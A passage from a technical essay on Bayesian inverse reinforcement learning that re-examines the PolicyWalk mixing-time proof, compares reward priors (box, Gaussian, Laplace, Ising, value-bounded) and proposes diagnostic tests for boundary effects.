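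The theory also assumes a "lazy" walk, which stays where it is on half of its steps, as *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) notes in restating Applegate and Kannan's results. The 2007 listing doesn't include these pauses. If the program picks only neighbours inside the box and the posterior is flat, it accepts every move. It then alternates forever between two halves of the grid, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, so its distribution never settles. Averages over the run are unaffected, and adding the pauses fixes the problem but doubles the number of steps needed.

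### Checking the proof

Ramachandran and Amir apply the lemma to f(R) = α Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i), the short form of the log-likelihood. Every Q* value lies between -R_max/(1 - γ) and R_max/(1 - γ). They pick an arbitrary policy π and let f_π be the same sum with the values of π in place of the optimal ones. This f_π is linear in the rewards, never exceeds f, and by their count falls below it by at most 2αNR_max/(1 - γ). Therefore

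f(λR₁ + (1 - λ)R₂) ≥ λf_π(R₁) + (1 - λ)f_π(R₂) ≥ λf(R₁) + (1 - λ)f(R₂) - 2αNR_max/(1 - γ)

The last term is the paper's B, which stays bounded as N grows if R_max = O(1/N). The paper also shows that L = O(N). With d = R_max, the lemma then bounds the mixing time by a quantity of order N² × (1/N²) × N² × log(1/ε) = N² log(1/ε).

**The number of observations.** The sum has one term for each observation, so its bound should contain k, not N:

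B = 2αkR_max/(1 - γ)

The two formulas agree if the expert demonstrates one action in every state. With 10,000 observations of a process with 100 states, the published formula gives a value of B that is a hundred times too small. With ten observations, B does not depend on the number of states N, so the box need not shrink as N grows. The condition for a bounded B is R_max = O(1/k), where k is the number of observations.

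To bound the steepness L of f, Ramachandran and Amir divide the largest possible change in f by a distance of order 1/N. This step is invalid because two rewards can be arbitrarily close together, and dividing by a smaller distance gives a larger ratio. A different argument reaches the same conclusion. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that add up to 1/(1 - γ). If each reward changes by at most h, the value of any fixed policy changes by at most h/(1 - γ), and so does the value of the best policy. Hence L = αk/(1 - γ), which is of order N when k = N.

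The short form leaves out the softmax denominator, and this omission changes the posterior completely. The proof still works with the denominator restored, because any function of bounded range is nearly concave. If the highest and lowest values of f in the box differ by W, the lemma's second condition holds with B = W, because its left-hand side is at least the lowest value and the average on the right is at most the highest.

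With two actions, the demonstrated action's lead lies between -D and D, where D = 2γR_max/(1 - γ). The log-probability of one observation then has a range of at most

ln σ(αD) - ln σ(-αD) = αD

Summing over k observations gives W = 2αγkR_max/(1 - γ), slightly less than the B above. With more actions, the range of each log-probability is still below 2αD, so W at most doubles, and L also at most doubles.

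### A shorter proof

Bounded range also gives a guarantee directly, without Applegate and Kannan's lemma. For a lazy walk, the relaxation time is the maximum, over all functions g on the grid, of the variance of g divided by half its mean squared change in one step. We compare the posterior with a flat target, where F_max and F_min are the highest and lowest posterior densities on the grid.

The walk crosses between two neighbouring points at a rate proportional to the smaller of their densities, which is at least F_min. Replacing the flat target by the posterior therefore multiplies the denominator by at least F_min, up to a normalizing factor. It multiplies the variance by at most F_max, up to the same factor. The ratio grows by at most F_max/F_min, which is at most e^W. If the program rejects moves that leave the box, the relaxation time is therefore at most

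2e^W n / (1 - cos(π/m))

where m is the number of grid points per axis and the 2 accounts for the pauses. This bound needs neither concavity nor a limit on steepness, and it shows the effect of the grid step through m. If W and m stay fixed, it grows like N instead of N². Starting from a uniformly random grid point provides the warm start and adds only about W/2 to the logarithm of 1/ε. Theorem 4 is therefore true for the full softmax, with a better dependence on the number of states, provided that αkR_max/(1 - γ) stays bounded.

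### What the condition means in numbers

The notation O(1/N) doesn't show how small the box has to be. For N = k = 100, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the table gives the factors in each bound, except log(1/ε) and, for the lemma, an unknown constant. The direct bound uses 21 grid points per axis and sets W = B. The last column gives the highest probability with which the modelled expert can choose the better of two actions, even when the choice has permanent consequences.

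| R_max | B | Lemma's bound | Direct bound | Highest probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10^1,747 | 10^873 | above 0.9999999 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 2 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^12 | 0.545 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 18,000 | 49,000 | 0.502 |

The middle row sets R_max = 1/N, the most natural reading of the theorem's condition. The factor e^(2B) is then e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, so the guarantee is polynomial in N but useless in practice. Reducing B from 20 to 1 requires R_max = 0.0005.

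At that size, a hundred demonstrations change the relative density of any two rewards by at most a factor of e. A density that varies by a factor of c is furthest from uniform when it takes only two values, √c and 1/√c times the uniform density. Its total variation distance from uniform is then (√c - 1)/(√c + 1), which is about 0.24 for c = e. The demonstrations can therefore change the probability of any statement about the rewards by at most about 24 percentage points, whatever the expert did.

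Rejection sampling can draw from a posterior this flat without a Markov chain. It draws a reward uniformly from the box and keeps it with probability equal to its density divided by the density's upper bound. The accepted samples are exact and independent, and for B = 1 each takes at most e, or about 2.7, draws on average. Each draw requires solving the decision process from scratch, which PolicyWalk mostly avoids, but PolicyWalk's mixing guarantee requires tens of thousands of steps. For any B, rejection sampling needs at most e^B draws per accepted sample on average, while the lemma's bound grows like e^(2B).

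### Rescaling the rewards afterwards

Rescaling the posterior mean afterwards, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest, does not repair the theorem, because with α fixed the smaller box has already changed the posterior. The mean of this changed posterior can even have a different optimal policy.

Suppose state X has three actions, which lead to end states 1, 2 and 3, and the agent stays in whichever end state it reaches. In another state, Y, one action leads to end state 2, and the other leads to end state 1 or 3 with equal probability. The learner has seen the expert only in X, where it chose the three end states 141, 52 and 7 times, respectively. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1/9, so a difference of 1 between two end states' rewards multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by e.

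With R_max = 3, the posterior means of the three rewards are about 1.5, 0.5 and -1.5. In Y, going to end state 2 is worth 0.5 per step and the gamble is worth 0 on average, so the learner goes to end state 2.

In this box B is 1,333, so the theorem would call for a much smaller one. Setting B = 1 requires R_max = 0.00225. The log-likelihood is almost linear over such small rewards, and the posterior mean of reward j is approximately

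(k_j - k/3) R_max²/3

where k_j is the number of times the expert chose end state j. Scaling these means back up by 1,333 gives 0.17, -0.03 and -0.13. The gamble is now worth 0.02 and end state 2 is worth -0.03, so the learner gambles. The original posterior uses the logarithms of the choice frequencies, which show that end state 3 is much worse than end state 2. The small box uses the frequencies themselves, so end state 1's lead of 89 choices over end state 2 outweighs end state 2's lead of 45 over end state 3.

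Raising α by the same factor of 1,333 would restore the original posterior. It would also restore B = 1,333, because B depends on α and R_max only through their product. The steepness L would rise by the same factor, leaving dL unchanged. Changing the units therefore cannot strengthen the guarantee for a given posterior.

### Fast chains outside the guarantee

PolicyWalk can mix quickly even when the upper bound is large. In the 2007 scatter plots for 16 states, its samples looked much like rewards drawn without PolicyWalk. If the box ran from -1 to 1, as the axes do, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, a single demonstration would already make B = 20. Ramachandran and Amir also ran PolicyWalk on processes with up to 1,000 states, but they did not measure mixing.

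B can also be large when no valley blocks the walk. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions. The first leads to a choice between permanent end states with rewards r₁ and r₂, and the second leads to one with reward r₃. Both routes take two steps, and all other rewards are known and equal. With γ = 0.9, the first action's value exceeds the second's by 8.1 × (max(r₁, r₂) - r₃). Let α = R_max = 1, and suppose the expert took the first action 100 times.

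At (1, -1, 1) and (-1, 1, 1) the two actions tie, and each observation has probability ½. At the midpoint, (0, 0, 1), the lead is -8.1. The log-likelihood there is lower by

100 × [ln(1 + e^8.1) - ln 2] ≈ 741

so B is at least 741 and the lemma's exponential factor is at least 10^643. But PolicyWalk can go around the midpoint. It can raise r₂ first and lower r₁ afterwards, so that the larger of the two never falls and the likelihood never drops. The lemma considers the straight line between two rewards, while the walk needs only some path of high density.

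The chain can also be slow when B = 0. With one state and two actions, the full softmax log-likelihood is concave for every R_max, so the exponential factor disappears. For the earlier example of an expert who chose each action 5,000 times, with α = R_max = 1, the steepness L is 10,000 × tanh(1), or about 7,600, and the lemma's bound of n²d²L² is about 230 million steps. With δ = 1/L, the earlier formula for this ridge gives a relaxation time of about 190 million proposals, so the bound is realistic here for the grid step it assumes. With δ = 0.04, the formula gave 9,500 proposals. A user who chose the grid step to satisfy the proof would make this chain about 20,000 times slower than necessary.

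## Other priors and tests for boundary effects

In the box prior, R_max sets both the typical size of a reward and its maximum size. Gaussian and Laplace priors set a typical size without a hard limit. Other proposals limit the values instead of the rewards, or start from how well the expert performs. All of these alternatives still require the user to choose a scale.

### Gaussian and Laplace priors

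Under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the posterior for r/τ depends on τ only through ατ, just as the scaled box posterior depends only on αR_max. The difference shows when an expert is more consistent than the box allows. Take the process with one state and two actions, with α = 1 and an expert who chose a in all 100 observations. A reward in the box with R_max = 1 has variance 1/3. Under a Gaussian with the same variance, the most probable rewards are d/2 and -d/2, where d maximizes

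100 ln σ(d) - ¾d²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 100/(1 + exp(d)) = 1.5d, so d is about 3.04. The most probable reward in the box has d = 2, because the box ends there. A Laplace prior with the same variance replaces the penalty ¾d² with 2.45d.

| Identical choices | Box | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.04 | 3.68 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4.90 | 6.01 |

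The Gaussian and Laplace estimates keep growing, but only logarithmically. If the expert instead chooses a 95% of the time, a reward difference of 2.94 reproduces this behaviour. With 10,000 observations, the Gaussian estimate is within 0.01 of that value, while the box estimate is still 2.

The Laplace and Gaussian priors both suit tasks where most rewards are negligible, but the Laplace prior makes rare large rewards much more probable. If each prior is scaled to put 90% of its probability within 0.1 of zero, a reward larger than 0.5 in absolute value has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the Laplace prior and about 2 × 10^-16 under the Gaussian. Ramachandran and Amir state, without proof, that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy.

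High dimension still affects a prior without hard bounds. With 100 independent Gaussian rewards, the root-mean-square reward is within about 7% of the prior standard deviation τ in two thirds of draws. A Gaussian prior therefore puts most of its probability on a narrow range of overall reward sizes, much as the box prior does for the span of the rewards.

Recent work mostly uses Gaussian priors, but offers little evidence for choosing them over others. In their 2026 paper on variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues drew each gridworld state's true reward from a Gaussian with mean -1 and used the same Gaussian as the prior. For lunar-landing and highway-driving tasks, they used Gaussian processes with initial standard deviations of 50 and 1, chosen to roughly match the size of each task's rewards. They did not compare priors, but they varied the assumed rationality coefficient and found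 it better to slightly underestimate the expert's rationality than to overestimate it.

### Priors for goals and for neighbouring states

The Beta prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest for planning problems with a few goals has a density proportional to

1 / √((r/R_max)(1 - r/R_max))

and applies to rewards between 0 and R_max. About 20% of draws fall in the top tenth of the range and another 20% in the bottom tenth, compared with 10% each for a uniform distribution. The formula is symmetric, however, so in a process with 100 states it predicts about 50 rewards in the upper half. A prior for a few goals among many ordinary states would need different exponents on the two factors.

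Independent priors also ignore similarities between states. In the adventure games that Ramachandran and Amir studied, an agent explores a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no features describes each state, including whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature, and neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. To express this, they borrowed the Ising model from the physics of magnetism:

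P(R) = (1/Z) exp(-J Σ R(s)R(s') - H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. With these signs, a negative J makes neighbours tend to agree.

This prior depends on the box even more than the uniform prior does. Without a bound on the rewards, its integral is infinite for any J and H. Inside the box, the exponent is linear in each reward, so the density is highest at a corner. Suppose J = -1, H = 0 and R_max = 1, and a state has ten neighbours that all have reward 0.5. The density of the state's own reward r is then proportional to exp(5r), and its mean is 0.80, which is higher than the neighbours' rewards and closer to the upper bound.

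Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base, then plotted the reward error under the uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors for 10 to 1,000 states. They report that the Ising prior did "significantly better" than the other two, but give no values for J or H and no results for the learned policies. The experiment supports using knowledge about which states are alike. It is weaker evidence for the Ising prior itself, since a Gaussian prior with correlated rewards could express the same knowledge without pulling rewards towards the bounds.

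### Bounding values and advantages

The uniform box gives different policies different volumes. Lazzati and Metelli remove this imbalance with a prior that they proposed in a 2025 preprint and published in 2026. It is uniform over a different set of state-action rewards. For a softmax expert, the set contains every reward whose optimal values and advantages satisfy

|V*(s)| ≤ C₁ and |A*(s, a)| ≤ C₂

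for all states and actions, where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the user chooses.

For an optimal expert, the limit on the values has to vary with the policy. To see why, fix a deterministic policy π in a process with S states and A actions. Each reward that makes π optimal corresponds to one choice of S values and S(A - 1) advantages, where the advantages are zero or negative. The map from these numbers to rewards is linear, and it multiplies volume by D = |det(I - γP)|, where P contains the transition probabilities between states under π. Lazzati and Metelli let the values range between plus and minus C₁D^(-1/S). The volume of rewards for π is then

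D × (2C₁D^(-1/S))^S × C₂^(S(A-1)) = (2C₁)^S C₂^(S(A-1))

The factor D cancels, so every deterministic policy gets the same volume.

In the earlier process where the agent can leave s₁ but never return, D is (1 - γ)² for the policies that stay and 1 - γ for those that leave, or 0.01 and 0.1 when γ = 0.9. A common limit on the values would give each policy that leaves ten times as much volume as each that stays. With the adjusted limits, 10C₁ for staying and 3.16C₁ for leaving, each of the four policies has a share of one quarter. Under the box prior, the shares were 0.175 for each policy that stays and 0.325 for each that leaves.

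For a softmax expert, the learner considers all rewards that reproduce one stochastic policy. The policy fixes the advantages, and the values can vary within the same limits for every policy, so the slices have equal volume if C₂ is large enough. The preprint's condition on C₂ is slightly too weak. For example, with α = 1 and two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the condition requires C₂ ≥ ln(1/(2 × 0.1)) = 1.61, but the rarer action has an advantage of -ln 9 = -2.20. C₂ = 1.7 meets the condition, yet this policy's slice would have no volume. The result holds if C₂ ≥ (1/α) ln(1/p), where p is the smallest action probability the user wants to allow.

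The average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid, has a simple formula for each model of the expert. They omit positive scale factors and constant shifts, which do not affect planning. The maximum-entropy expert in the table is the entropy-regularized expert described earlier.

| Model of the expert | Centroid for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a in s, 0 if it takes another action, 1/A if it never visits s |
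| Maximum entropy | ln π(a given s) |
| Softmax | ln π(a given s) minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in s |

The first row follows from symmetry. The values average zero, and the advantage of an action the expert rejects averages -C₂/2. In a state the expert never visits, each action is optimal in an equal share of the possible policies, so its average advantage is -C₂/2 × (A - 1)/A. Adding C₂/2 and dividing by C₂/2 gives 0 for rejected actions, 1 for chosen actions and 1/A for actions in unvisited states. The other two formulas assume that the expert visits every state.

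Computing these averages requires neither a sampler nor the transition probabilities. For an optimal expert, the algorithm only has to record which action the expert takes in each state it visits. Suppose the expert visits 20 states, each appearing in at least a tenth of trajectories, and each trajectory has at least as many steps as the process has states. By Lazzati and Metelli's bound, about 60 trajectories (ln(20/0.05)/0.1) are then enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

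The centroid and the box average imply different reasons for the expert's behaviour. If an optimal expert stays in s₁ in the process without a way back, the centroid gives its action a reward of 1, the rejected action 0 and both actions in s₂ 0.5. For γ close to 1 and R_max = 1, the box average gives them 0.5, 0 and -0.25. Under the box average, the expert stays because rewards in s₂ are low, whereas under the centroid it stays because the action of leaving has a low reward. If the two actions in s₁ swap effects, an agent that plans with the box average still stays in s₁, but one that plans with the centroid repeats the expert's action and therefore leaves.

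The new prior has other drawbacks. It depends on the environment and on the model of the expert, so a user cannot read it as a belief about what people want. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this may seem odd and describe the prior as a mathematical tool. A prior that is balanced across policies in one environment can also favor some policies over others in a new one. In their example, state s₁ has two actions that both stay there, and s₂ is a separate state with one action. In the new environment, the second action in s₁ leads to s₂ instead. With C₁ = 1, C₂ = 2 and γ close to 1, their formulas give the policy of staying in s₁ a share of one third and the policy of leaving two thirds. The box prior gives each policy one half, since the choice depends only on which of two independent rewards is larger. Finally, the method needs a finite table of states, and Lazzati and Metelli leave large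 and continuous problems to future work.

The new prior also has hard boundaries. In the one-state process with a softmax expert, it makes the difference d uniform between -C₂ and C₂, whereas the box gives d a triangular density. If the expert always chooses a, the posterior for d still concentrates near the limit. With C₂ = 2R_max, the average distance of d from the limit is about 1/(kg) for large k, half the distance under the box.

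### A prior on how good the expert is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, consider the softmax form "rather awkward and hard to justify". They propose that users instead specify a prior on how close to optimal the expert is. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward if its value in every state is less than ε below that of the best policy. For each policy that the demonstrations make plausible, the method draws ε from the user's prior and spreads probability over the rewards for which the policy is ε-optimal, in proportion to some base measure.

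If the base measure is the box, this approach removes one of its boundary effects. In the two-action process, repeated choices of a affect the inferred rewards only by making the learner more certain that the expert's policy is "always a". For ε close to zero, the reward is uniform over the half of the box where r_a exceeds r_b, so r_a has a mean of R_max/3. A larger ε lowers that mean. Under the softmax model with αR_max = 1, a thousand identical choices raise the mean of r_a to 0.99R_max. The effect of volume remains, however, because the base measure determines how probability is distributed within each set. A flat base measure also still needs a bound.

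The computation is also demanding. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite list of candidate reward functions, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf bound the expected error in the values by (2 + ½√(ln K))/((1 - γ)√K) for K sampled policies. With γ = 0.9 and K = 10,000, the bound is 0.35 for values that range from 0 to 10. Each sampled policy must be compared with every candidate reward function, and a short list of candidates covers a high-dimensional box poorly.

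### When to keep the box

Statisticians generally advise against hard bounds that do not come from the problem itself. *Special-case distribution issues*, in the manual for the widely used Bayesian statistics program Stan, advises against uniform priors because people are rarely sure that a parameter lies inside a given range unless logic or physics requires it, and because the sudden drop in density at the edge causes trouble for the sampler. The manual suggests soft constraints, such as a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 instead of a uniform one between 0 and 1. *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors*, a 2017 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, warns of computational problems when the true value lies near a boundary. A post on Stan's forum, *Interval constraints affect posterior means*, adds that a box drawn around the maximum-likelihood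 estimate leaves that estimate unchanged but can change the posterior mean.

Sometimes the range of possible rewards is known. In their Atari experiments, Bajgar and colleagues trained on rewards that the software had reduced to their signs, so no reward could lie outside the range from -1 to 1. A survey that asks people to rate outcomes from 0 to 10 would also give a known range. A known range justifies the prior's bounds but not the uniform density between them. In Pong, for example, the reward is zero except when a player scores.

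Lazzati and Metelli list three practical advantages of the box: it is simple to represent, it is centred on zero and it gives equal weight to every reward inside it. Its assumptions are also easy to state, since a reader who knows α, R_max and the process can calculate how decisive the expert can be. If the expert is optimal, R_max does not affect the planned policy. The box is therefore a reasonable choice when the task supplies its bounds, or when the expert is close to optimal and the user needs only a policy for the same environment. If the expert is softmax and R_max is a guess, a Gaussian prior is usually safer.

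### Tests without demonstrations

A user who keeps the box can check for most of its boundary effects. The first check is to run the sampler with no demonstrations. Each reward should then be uniform between −R_max and R_max, with a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 0.58R_max and 2.5% of samples within 0.05R_max of each wall. Any departure comes from the sampler. In a continuous sampler, even a few rewards at exactly R_max point to clipping, and a pile-up near both walls suggests that the sampler omits the Jacobian term for a change of variables.

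Some errors show up only in long runs. Suppose a grid walk with two rewards and 41 points per axis proposes only neighbours inside the box and makes no correction. A given reward is then at one of its limits in 3.7% of samples instead of 4.9%. It takes about 3,000 independent samples for this gap to reach three times the standard error.

This test cannot detect a missing softmax denominator, because it uses no demonstrations and so never evaluates the likelihood. A direct check is to compute the log-likelihood of some demonstrations at a reward R, then again after adding the same constant to every entry of R. If episodes cannot end, the two results should agree up to rounding error, but with the short form of the likelihood they differ.

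Another exact check uses the fact that the scaled posterior depends only on αR_max. Doubling R_max and the grid step while halving α should double the sampled rewards and change nothing else. A PolicyWalk run with the same random numbers should visit the same sequence of rewards, each doubled. If it does not, the program contains a fixed scale somewhere, such as a tolerance for deciding when two actions tie.

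### Tests with demonstrations

With demonstrations, it is better to count samples near the walls separately for each reward. Counting vectors with at least one reward near a wall is uninformative when there are many rewards, because nearly every vector drawn from the prior has one. In the two-action process, suppose the expert always chooses a. If αR_max is very large, r_a lies within 0.05R_max of its upper wall in 4.9% of samples, twice the prior share of 2.5%, because more of the allowed volume lies there. With αR_max = 1 and 100 observations, the share is about half. A share that high indicates that the likelihood is still increasing at the wall.

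Doubling R_max while keeping α fixed shows whether the boundary affects the posterior. The table gives the posterior mean of d, calculated by numerical integration, for α = 1 and 100 observations.

| R_max | Expert chose a 80 times | Expert chose a 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 5.61 |

In the first column, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.39 throughout, and the choice of R_max soon stops mattering. In the second, the estimate increases with R_max, so the user should report only that a is better and that the data place no upper limit on the difference. The user should also compare the planned policy across values of R_max, because rewards that grow in proportion to R_max are harmless for planning if the policy stays the same.

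To compare several chains, the user should first remove the shifts that the likelihood ignores. For rewards on states, this usually means subtracting each sample's average from all its entries. In the earlier run of 1,000 proposals, only the level mixed poorly, while the difference between the two actions mixed well. Comparing the raw rewards would not reveal this. For rewards on state-action pairs, comparing advantages removes all potential-based shaping. However, if the agent will later plan in a process where episodes can end, the level matters and the chains must agree on it too.

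Reports should state α and R_max together, along with what they imply about behaviour. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) make the general point in their title, *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*. A 2018 blog post on choice models, *Your model gives you a lot of information about what your prior shouldn't be*, warns that even normal priors with standard deviation 1 can imply choice probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and recommends simulating from the prior. In inverse reinforcement learning, this means drawing rewards from the prior, solving the Markov decision process for each draw and recording how often the modelled expert would choose the best action.

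As with the box, how often a normal prior strongly favors one action depends on the decision process. With α = 1 and standard normal rewards, the better of two actions has a probability above 0.95 in 4% of draws if the choice affects only one step. If the choice leads permanently to one of two states and γ = 0.9, the share is 82%.

Finally, the user can test the whole procedure by drawing rewards from the prior, simulating an expert, running the inference and counting how often the 90% credible intervals contain the true rewards. In 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues found that these intervals contained 89% of the true rewards with their sampler, 90% with their variational method and 52% with an earlier variational method. Good coverage in this test shows only that the computation works. To check whether the prior suits the task, the user has to draw the true rewards from a different distribution,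 such as one with a few goals among many zeros.
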